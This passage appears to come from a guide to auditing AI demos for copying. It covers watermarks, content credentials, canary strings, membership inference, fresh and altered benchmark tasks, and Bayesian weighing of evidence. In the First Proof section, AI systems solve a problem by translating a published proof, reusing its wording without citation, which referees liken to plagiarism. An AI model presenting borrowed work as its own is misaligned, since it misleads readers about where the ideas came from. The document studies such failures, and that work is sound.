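Google also uses the name SynthID for its watermarks in other media. In images, SynthID hides a signal in the pixels, and a detector built for that signal looks for it. Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google (2026) also named Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as partners.

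The public can check pictures and sound much more easily than text.

| Check | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID check | Anyone, in the Gemini app, Search and Chrome | Images, video and audio |
| OpenAI's web tool | Anyone | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI's own tools |
| Claude Content Checker | Anyone | Content credentials issued by Claude |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's text detectors | Approved organizations | Text from that company's models |

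OpenAI publishes no error rates with its tool. Its developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns that compression, cropping, screenshots and format changes can weaken or erase a signal. It also says that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out another company's model or one of OpenAI's, since some older OpenAI models added no mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a missing mark should lower the chance that a model made the picture.

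### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record in a file's metadata. It follows the C2PA standard, written by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record lists what happened to the file, for example that an AI model generated it or that someone cropped it. It also holds a cryptographic hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes.

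The company that makes the tool signs the record with a private key. A checking program confirms the signature against the company's public certificate, recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the hash in the record. If someone has altered the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hashes differ and the credential is invalid.

OpenAI's checker can return the issuer's name, the model and the time of generation. It also reports whether the record is trusted, valid, invalid or missing. It counts OpenAI's credentials as detected only if the record is valid or trusted, lists OpenAI as the issuer and includes a step in which AI generated the content.

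Some cameras also sign their images. Google's Pixel 10 phones add credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, and 9to5Google reports that Google is bringing them to video on the Pixel 8 and later. But a signature shows only which tool made the record. A phone would also sign a photo of a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and uploading, resizing or converting a picture can also remove it. OpenAI therefore uses both SynthID, which is more likely to survive such changes, and credentials, which contain more information. The checker may find only one of them in a file. The developers' guide gives an example in which it finds a trusted credential but no SynthID.

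### What a mark adds to an audit of a demo

A SynthID mark in a company's demo clip is good evidence that an AI tool generated or altered at least part of it. Filmed footage passed off as generated would normally have no mark, but a generated clip might also have lost its mark, so an auditor should ask for the original file. The file's content credentials may name the model and the date, and may show that someone edited the clip afterwards. A company that describes a clip as unedited output should be able to supply a file whose record lists no editing.

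The evidence is weaker for text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Claude's translations carry the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word, so a proof that a mathematician wrote in French and Claude translated into English would look like Claude's work. Conversely, mathematicians rewrote the model's proof of OpenAI's unit distance result before the company published it. A watermark would probably not have survived the rewriting, and OpenAI had not yet begun to watermark text.

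Neither a valid mark nor a missing one shows whether the content is new. If a video model exactly reproduced a shot from a film, the copy would carry the same watermark and credentials as a new clip from that model. A drawing made by hand has no mark, whether the artist invented it or traced it.

Memorized text may lack a watermark that new text would have. When a model reproduces a memorized book, it gives almost every next word a probability close to 1, which leaves SynthID-Text hardly any choices to influence. But an auditor can't treat a faint watermark as a sign of copying, because code, formulas and edited text have faint watermarks too.

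### Canary strings and copyright traps

Marks planted in human work can show what a model was trained on. A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has one made up of a warning against training on the data and a long random identifier. Model developers can search their data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Outsiders can later test whether a model can reproduce the identifier.

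Canaries, the random identifiers that makers plant in a benchmark, make good controls easy to find. An auditor who can see token probabilities generates 999 other identifiers in the same way and compares the probabilities the model assigns to all 1,000. The makers could just as easily have drawn any of them, so a model that never saw the benchmark is no more likely to give the highest probability to the real one than to any other. If it does, the p-value is 1/1,000.

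In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure for such tests:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number is the model's top choice, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − 0 ≈ 30 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits, and the chance of ranking that high by luck is one in a million.

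If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, its training data included some text that contains the string. That text may be the benchmark itself or a web page about the benchmark that quotes the string. The benchmark questions may be in the training data even if the model can't reproduce the string, because people copy questions to other sites without it.

Copyright traps apply the idea to books and articles. An author adds invented sentences that appear nowhere else, as mapmakers once drew fake streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. On a web page, the author can hide the sentences from readers but leave them in the code that a crawler collects.

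Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried this in 2024 by putting traps in books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Existing membership tests couldn't detect the books themselves, or even medium-length trap sentences repeated 100 times. Only longer traps repeated many times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75. Needing so much repetition is a weakness because developers routinely delete duplicates. The group later found that a model memorized traps with a few words changed in each copy nearly as well as exact repeats, and these altered copies are harder to filter out.

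### Traces of watermarked text

A model trained on the output of another company's watermarked model may also learn a slight preference for the same words after the same contexts. The company that holds the watermark key can prompt the new model and run its usual detector on the answers. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found that this test could give p-values below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the text used for extra training carried a watermark.

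The result would show that a model learned from another model's text, but not which text. It could still help outsiders check a demo if the company says it built its model without using a rival's output. The result will become harder to interpret as more chatbots add watermarks, because any crawler can pick up the marked text spreading across the web.

### Randomized publication

Zhang and colleagues accept planted marks as evidence because the owner can choose them at random. An author could do this as follows.

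1. Pick 100 places in a body of work where two wordings are equally good, such as "sofa" and "couch".
2. Flip a coin for each place, publish the wording it selects, and keep the other private.
3. Deposit a dated record of both versions and the coin flips with someone independent.
4. When a new model comes out, check which wording it gives the higher probability in each place.
5. Count how often it prefers the published one.

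If the model never trained on the work, or on anything that quotes it, it should prefer the published wording about half the time. Even if it favours "sofa" nine times out of ten, the coin will have selected "sofa" in only about half the places. Without the coin, the author's habits would bias the test, because authors and models both tend to favour common phrasings.

Suppose the model prefers the published wording in 65 of the 100 places. The chance of 65 or more for a model that never trained on the work is

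P = [C(100, 65) + C(100, 66) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of 100. That is about 0.2%. Unlike a p-value from newer lecture notes, it doesn't depend on how well anyone matched the controls. If the author tests 20 models, though, the chance that at least one reaches 65 by luck is about 3.5%.

The coin flips must happen before a work is published, and so before any model trains on it. An author can still write an alternative wording after publication, but the published version will not have been chosen at random. No one can add a mark to the training data of a finished model.

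The main difficulty is that training on a text once leaves a weak signal. If training makes the model prefer the published wording 60% of the time, the author needs about 250 places for an 80% chance of reaching p = 0.01. At 55%, the author needs about 1,000. A novelist or a newspaper archive could supply that many, but the writer of one set of lecture notes probably couldn't. A developer who paraphrases its data before training would also erase many of the chosen wordings.

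### Palimpsestic membership inference

Developers usually shuffle their training data randomly, and a language model remembers recent training examples better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) uses the order of the shuffle to test whether one model derives from another. The title compares the model's memory to a palimpsest, a parchment that scribes scraped clean and wrote on again, leaving traces of the older text.

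To test a suspect model, the original developer measures the probability it assigns to each of the original model's training examples, then correlates those probabilities with the order in which the original was trained on them. Because a random shuffle set that order, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, whatever the data contained. A modified copy should assign slightly higher probabilities to later examples.

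The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over many examples. For 78,000 examples of 64 tokens each, or about five million tokens, a correlation of 0.02 is 0.02 × √78,000 ≈ 5.6 standard deviations from zero. An unrelated model would produce a correlation at least that high about once in 100 million tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made by further training open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For all but six, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The three Pythia models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also seems to have revealed an error in Pythia's documentation. One widely used model, supposedly trained on data without duplicates, matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value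 of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The method also works when the suspect model returns only text, since the developer can estimate the probabilities from its answers. Working from a text alone, without access to the model that wrote it, is harder. One version counts how many eight-token phrases the text shares with each part of the training data, and needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. In an experiment on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely because the researchers had only two retrained copies to compare with.

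All these tests need the developer's training order, which closed labs don't publish. Outsiders can run them only on open models such as OLMo and Pythia, or with the developer's help. As a compromise, the team suggests that developers release the order of part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check a result.

The test can help an auditor search for the source of a demo, though it can't show that a particular output is a copy. Suppose a start-up demonstrates a model that it says it trained from scratch, and the test shows that the model derives from OLMo. The start-up's claim is then false, and the auditor knows where much of the model's training data came from and can search that data directly.

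## Testing the model on fresh and altered tasks

An auditor can also test whether the model still performs well on tasks where it has nothing to copy. Outsiders can use this test as a substitute for retraining the model without the suspected source. The auditor can use tasks written after the training data ended, questions their owner keeps secret, altered versions of the demo task, or unsolved problems.

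### Tasks newer than the training data

If a model's training data ended in June 2026, the model can't have memorized a problem that someone first wrote in July. Developers' cutoff dates can be vague, as OpenAI's is for GPT-5.5, so the auditor should choose problems written at least a few months after the stated cutoff. The auditor should also turn off the model's search tools, which can find pages published after the cutoff.

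The answer to a new problem may already follow from published work. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research, dropped two candidate problems for this reason while preparing its second round in spring 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A model's answer immediately reduced one to a published result, and a search with a language model found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. An auditor should therefore search for earlier sources of fresh tasks too.

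The fresh tasks should also be about as hard as the demo. Success on new school exercises is weak evidence that a model could prove a research theorem unaided.

### Private test sets

If the questions stay secret, their age doesn't matter. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is partly secret. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the test and has 28 of the 48 problems in the test's hardest part, along with their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20.

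Outsiders can use this split as a check, because a model that OpenAI had trained on the 28 problems should do better on those than on the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage on the 28, but there is no sign of one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 98% on Tier 4. If the score covers all 48 problems, the model missed only one, so it solved at least 19 of the 20 that Epoch had held back.

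Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the test questions to the company that runs it, which makes the questions hard to keep secret. First Proof asked its contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except under an agreement that the provider would keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so the organizers left it out of their early screening.

### Altered versions of the demo task

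To alter a task, the auditor changes details that a memorized answer would get wrong and keeps the method the same. The measure is

drop = accuracy on the original − accuracy on the variants

A test question might be "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3. How many are left?" The answer is 21. A variant might be "Omar buys 7 boxes of 12 tiles and breaks 5. How many are left?" The answer is 79. A model that can do the arithmetic should get both right, while a model that only remembers the first may answer 21 again.

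If a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 80 of 100 altered versions, its score drops by 10 points. The standard error of that drop is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 5 points, so 10 points is about the smallest drop that can be distinguished from chance with this many questions.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple popularised this kind of test with GSM-Symbolic, which they built by turning 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. The models they tested did worse when the numbers changed. The team suspected that the models were replaying reasoning steps from their training data.

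*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reexamined the same test and found several causes for the drop. Gemma-2b, a small model, showed no drop when the worked examples in the prompt had a clearer structure. Phi-2 showed none when the prompts used code, which suggests that it was simply bad at arithmetic. The researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data for only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B.

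A variant may also be harder than the original. Multiplying 7 by 12 is harder than multiplying 4 by 6, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematics as well as its wording. Variants can also be easier. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from a collection called MATH and kept only rewrites that passed a proof check. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, scored 21.1 points lower on the rewrites at the easiest level, but some other models improved, often because the rewriting had clarified a condition or made a diagram less necessary.

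The best answer to this objection is a matched control. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on original problems and fresh variants, including problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose questions circulate widely online. The control was Beyond-AIME, a set of problems at least as hard but less widely circulated. Both sets went through the same software, so if the software merely made problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both. The relevant measure is

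excess drop = drop on the suspected tasks − drop on the control tasks

On AIME problems, the excess drop was 13.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.4), and all 16 models showed an excess drop. Accuracy also fell more on older problems. It fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 problems and 6.9 on the 2025 ones when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, and by 15.1 and 6.3 when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. The 2024 problems had an extra year to spread across the web, so memorization explains this pattern better than difficulty does.

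A small drop in score is weaker evidence against copying than a large drop is for it, because the model may have already trained on variants. *DVD* (2026) gives the example of a problem about "16 students" in a competition rewritten as one about "sixteen participants" in a contest, a match that a check comparing wording misses. A model that trained on many such rewrites might also do well on an auditor's variants, so the auditor should change a problem's structure as well as its surface details.

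The same approach works outside mathematics. For a demo like Cursor's browser, the auditor could ask the model to support an invented style rule that no existing browser has. For a film clip, the auditor could change the order in which two people move and see whether the model follows the new order or reproduces the old one.

### First Proof's unpublished problems

The second round of First Proof combined fresh problems with expert judgment of novelty. Each of its ten problems had a human proof, at most eight pages long, that had never appeared online. The contributors wrote down in advance what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find, so that referees could compare an AI's approach with the human one.

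First Proof ran all the tests itself. Anyone could take part in the first round, in February 2026, and Nature notes that no one could independently check whether humans had helped the AIs. In the second round, four systems each had 24 hours and no human input. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work.

The four systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty expert referees graded them, two or three to each solution, without knowing which system had written which. The referees gave most weight to correctness but also assessed whether a solution contained new ideas and credited earlier work. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

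That count pools all four systems, so it is not a 70% score for any one of them, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The organizers had also removed problems that models solved in early screening, so the ten were harder for AI than a random sample of fresh problems.

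The novelty of the systems' work varied widely between problems. One system solved Problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise, with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which was in geometry.

Problem 2 is the most useful case for an auditor. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined to itself with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He restated the problem with a different kind of map so that no result in his paper would apply directly. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Several of the solutions reused his terms, labels and even phrasing, in places line by line, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution "would have been flagged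 for plagiarism". The fresh task kept the systems from copying a finished answer, but not from copying most of the argument.

In the third round, held in October 2026, five systems tried ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine and that Astra alone solved seven. Every submission from the one system built on an open-weight model contained major errors. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The problems and the scoring had changed since June, so the two rounds can't be pooled into one success rate.

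### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't copy a complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, uses 68 conjectures that were open in August. Thomas Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems then open on his website. The Aletheia study found old solutions to several problems marked open, but a forgotten solution is much less likely for these 68 because most have had decades of attention.

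Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how each test works.

1. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, and must prove either the conjecture or its opposite.
2. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.
3. It works without network access. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.
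4. A separate program, also offline, checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions of its own.

Epoch tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

These are the launch scores, and Epoch adds results for newer models to its website. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Among the models Epoch had tested by then, the latest published training cutoff was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch can leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

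The scores probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance result as an example. The proof was 18 pages long in ordinary prose but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses. A model that scores 0% may therefore have produced a genuine proof elsewhere.

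Epoch made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved some of them repeatedly. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that its six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three. A model reciting one hidden source would probably have given the same argument each time.

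### Why an open problem does not measure novelty

A small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, so it is hard to tell how much of any one solution is new.

Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, Problem 548, illustrates the difficulty. Paul Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962 that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. The proof takes all n! orderings of the points and counts how many times, over all the orderings, the first point has a link to a later one. If the network has m links, the total is

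2m(n − 1)!

because each link can start from either end, and the remaining points can then come in any order. An induction shows that if some tree on k points is missing from the network, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so a network with more links than (k − 2)n/2 can't be missing any tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique. Choosing this count and finding the induction may be a new idea or only a skilful use of old ones. A proof checker can't determine which, and mathematicians have only begun to study the proof. Bloom considers Astra's proof of Problem 571 the hardest of the five, and expects it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to earlier research.

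### Two results that outside experts could judge

Experts have looked closely at both the correctness and novelty of a few results. One is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model found during an evaluation on open problems, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper that discussed the proof's correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, told Quanta Magazine that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that."

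Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the literature led the model towards the wrong answer. Nobody had successfully applied algebraic number theory to this problem, so the experts could classify the result fairly precisely as a new and difficult combination of known mathematics.

The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps given by polynomials, formulas built from sums and products. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said that it had come from work with Claude Fable 5.

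Anyone can check a counterexample like this by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The origin of the ideas is less clear. One mathematician believes that AI models had taken in his unfinished draft on a related question, and the formulas alone don't show how much Alpöge contributed. An explicit counterexample is easier to verify than a long proof, but it gives less evidence of how someone found it.

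### What a tester has to control

A fresh task rules out copying only if the tester also keeps the model from accessing sources during the test. Epoch did this by cutting off the network. But First Proof's second-round systems could fetch papers, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five third-round systems ran with web search.

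Letting a system read papers is reasonable when testing how useful it is, since mathematicians read papers too. But to judge whether its answer is new, the auditor then needs a log of every search the system ran and every page and file it opened. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether the systems that solved Schwartz's problem had memorized his paper or downloaded it. First Proof publishes its logs, while a company that shows a single demo may not.

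The prompt can also reveal the answer. First Proof's published problems come with the contributors' descriptions of their strategies, so pasting in the whole page gives the model a sketch of the proof. The later test in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* left out these descriptions and ran offline, because the solutions were public by then.

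Telling a model how hard a problem is can change the result. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. An auditor should choose one prompt wording in advance and use it for the original task, its variants and the fresh tasks. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the prompt may look like a drop in ability.

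The tester should also record what each attempt cost and the exact version of the model, since it may differ from the one behind the demo. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch tested it, so Epoch's software counted spending at an older model's rates. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch corrected for this afterwards and did not count a disproof of Problem 1 that had cost $405.

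### How far a fresh result supports the original demo

If a model proves a theorem in a demo and then solves 12 of 20 fresh problems of similar difficulty, it can evidently solve such problems without a source. Copying isn't needed to explain the demo, but the model may still have copied. The systems that borrowed from Schwartz's paper were among the strongest available, and one of the four found a new approach to Problem 5 in the same test.

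If the model solves none of the 20, the demo looks more suspicious. A model that solves a fraction p of such problems fails on all 20 with probability

(1 − p)^20

which is 5% when p is 14%. The model's true success rate is therefore probably below 14%. A single attempt that happened to succeed would then be surprising. But if the company tried 20 problems and showed only its success, a model with a 14% success rate would have given it at least one to show 95% of the time. The auditor needs to know how many problems the company tried.

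The company may also have spent more on each problem than the auditor can. In Epoch's tests, Astra disproved Problem 1 in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. An auditor with $300 would have seen it fail, and might have wrongly concluded that any disproof it showed came from somewhere else.

A close variant of the demo task gives the best evidence about the demo, but a model that has memorized the method can apply it to the variant. A model can borrow much less from its training data on an unrelated open problem, but success there is weaker evidence about the demo. An auditor with time for both should start with the variants, which take less work, and treat a large excess drop as a reason to search harder for a source.

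## Combining the evidence for an audit or a forecast

An audit often ends with several weak results, such as a search that found nothing, a membership score that could be due to chance, and a few fresh tasks that the model solved. Bayes' rule can combine them into one estimate if the auditor has some idea how often each test gives a wrong result. A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to decide how much weight to give a lab's announcement.

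### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After a test, the auditor updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the test result if the statement is true, divided by its chance if the statement is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

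The auditor has to choose which statement to test before weighing the evidence, because the same evidence has a different likelihood ratio for each statement. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, which have no known earlier solution. Feng and colleagues report that Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for those solutions, stresses how closely the arguments follow earlier human ones. For these four problems, it seems false that a human had already published a full solution, but true that the model took its main idea from published work.

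Success on fresh tasks is evidence that the model could have produced the demo's result without a source. It is almost no evidence about whether a human had produced that result first, so it doesn't belong in the estimate of that probability.

### A proof demo

Suppose a lab announces that its model has proved an obscure conjecture, and an auditor wants to estimate the chance that a human had already solved it. In the Aletheia study, three of the eight answers that the model proved on its own turned out to be in the literature, which gives a starting estimate of 37.5%, or odds of 3/5 = 0.6.

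The auditor searches and finds nothing. Nobody has measured how often such a search succeeds, so we assume that it finds an earlier solution 70% of the time when one exists. The chance of an empty search is then 30% if an earlier solution exists and 100% if none does, because a careful reader rejects false matches. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so the odds fall from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the chance that an earlier solution exists falls to 15%.

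That is probably too low, because the three known cases are only those that Google DeepMind's team found. If the team's search also caught 70% of sources, about 3 / 0.7 = 4.3 of the eight answers have a source. About 1.3 of the five "new" answers, or 26%, would then have a source that nobody has found.

| Share of existing sources that a search finds | Chance of an earlier solution after a clean search, starting from 37.5% | The same, corrected for sources the team missed |
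|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 90% |
| 50% | 23% | 60% |
| 70% | 15% | 26% |
| 90% | 6% | 7% |

The two columns agree only when searches are very good. If people had already discovered all five remaining solutions, as Feng and colleagues suspect, the true value is near the top row. Eight answers is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for three out of eight runs from 9% to 76%, so with a 70% search, the uncorrected estimate of 15% has a range of 3% to 48%.

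This starting rate does not fit a famous conjecture in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. They name three exceptions, Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which numerous papers had already studied. An auditor might judge that there is a 2% chance that a forgotten full solution to such a problem exists. If a search that would find 90% of such solutions found none, that chance would fall to about 0.2%.

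Models have also become stronger, which makes rediscovery a smaller share of their successes. Suppose 1,000 problems are marked open and 20 of them have forgotten solutions. A weak model solves 10 of the 20, because it has seen something close to the answer, and 10 of the other 980, so half of its successes are rediscoveries. A stronger model solves 16 of the 20 and 98 of the others, so only 14% of its successes are rediscoveries. By October 2026, the solved problems were no longer mostly obscure. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's results that month included 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking.

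For a famous problem, uncredited ideas are much more likely than a forgotten solution. Of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The share is at least 20%, since the experts may not have read the other eight as closely. Such sources can be easy to find. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a note on Yeshiva University's website, reports that a plain Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the relevant 2016 paper first. An hour later, OpenAI's own posting ranked above it, so an auditor should search early and save the results.

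### Tests that fail together

The likelihood ratios from three searches can be multiplied only if the searches' misses are independent. In that case, if each search finds 70% of sources, all three miss a source only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Starting from odds of 0.6 that an earlier solution exists, the chance would fall to 1.6% if all three find nothing.

But searches tend to miss the same sources, such as a paper that uses other terms or a thesis that nobody put online. Suppose one source in five is out of reach of every search, and each search finds 87.5% of the rest, or 70% of all sources. All three searches then miss a source 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20% of the time, and the chance falls only to 11%.

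To combine two tests correctly, the auditor needs to know how likely the second is to miss a source that the first missed. For example, after a search finds nothing, the auditor might ask specialists, who sometimes remember a remark that no search would turn up. Suppose they can recognise half of the sources that the search missed. If they recognise nothing, the odds that a source exists fall from 0.18 to 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. If they can recognise only a tenth of those sources, the probability is still 14%.

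Membership scores are even less independent of one another, because Min-K% Prob, Zlib and the plain loss all come from the same token probabilities. If the newer lecture notes used as controls are inherently harder to predict than the old ones, all three scores may wrongly suggest copying, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the evidence.

### A video demo

For a film clip, the auditor might start with a 20% chance that it copies a training clip. In the tests of video models described earlier, 19% to 33% of outputs copied the motion of a training clip when researchers chose prompts to trigger copying. A lab's own prompt is probably less likely to trigger copying, so 20% is a cautious figure.

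Suppose that when the auditor tested the search on 12 redrawn videos, it found two of the originals. If it finds nothing for the demo, the likelihood ratio is 10/12 = 0.83, which lowers the odds of copying from 0.25 to 0.21 and the probability from 20% to 17%. Running the clip through four search engines doesn't help much, since none of them reliably indexes the frames inside videos.

A match is much stronger evidence. Suppose the search turns up a candidate, and the demo is closer to it than any of 99 control clips is to its own best match. If the demo is a copy, the search has a 1/6 chance of finding the source, and the source then beats every control, say, 90% of the time, so the chance of this result is 15%. If the demo is not a copy, the chance is 1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 15, which raises the odds of copying from 0.25 to 3.75, or a probability of about 79%. Finding several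 matching shots in the same order would raise it further.

The search is worth running, but the auditor should expect to learn little from it most of the time. Even from the 79%, the auditor can't tell whether the model memorized the footage or somebody uploaded it as a reference.

### Counting the failures

Demos are successes that somebody chose to show. If a model solves each problem with probability 1% and a company tries 300 problems, the chance of at least one success is

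1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

and the company should expect about three. An outsider who sees only those three proofs can't tell this model from one that solves nearly everything.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that most evidence on AI's mathematical ability was not gathered under controlled conditions. Successes are announced "and failures are not", he writes, and companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how far earlier literature had already solved the problem. He had earlier described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into reporting bias, costs, human scaffolding and contamination. They add a fifth shortcoming, that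 nobody compares different models on the same problems, so outsiders can't tell when a model first became able to prove a given result.

Unreported failures also distort cost estimates. OpenAI said that each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that the company didn't say how many unsolved problems it had spent that much on. If it had tried 200 problems at $2,000 each to get ten solutions, each solution would have cost $40,000 once the failures were counted.

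Epoch AI's own runs on FrontierMath Erdős, which include every failure, show how large the difference can be. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. Including all the extra attempts, five solutions cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts and proved Problem 126 in all four, but it proved Problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, so its average success rate on those is probably below 1.7% per attempt. Published alone, the four results would have looked equally impressive despite these different success rates.

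Failed attempts don't make a correct proof less correct, and one proof of a hard conjecture is enough to show that a model can sometimes find such proofs. But the number of failures matters for predicting what the model will do next. It also matters when checking for copying, because a run over thousands of problems will pick out any whose answers are hidden in the training data.

### What to ask a lab for

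When a lab won't open its training data, an auditor can still ask it to run a nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the items in the corpus closest to the demo, measured by shared strings for text and by copy-detection score for pictures. The auditor should send the demo mixed in with control items, some of them old pages from Common Crawl and some written last week. If the lookup finds none of the old pages, it probably doesn't work. If it finds close matches for last week's items, its matches are weak evidence of copying. The lab can report only the distances and keep the documents private.

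| Request | What it helps to decide | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup on the lab's own corpus | Whether a source was in the training data | Google researchers' search for copies of Imagen's private training images |
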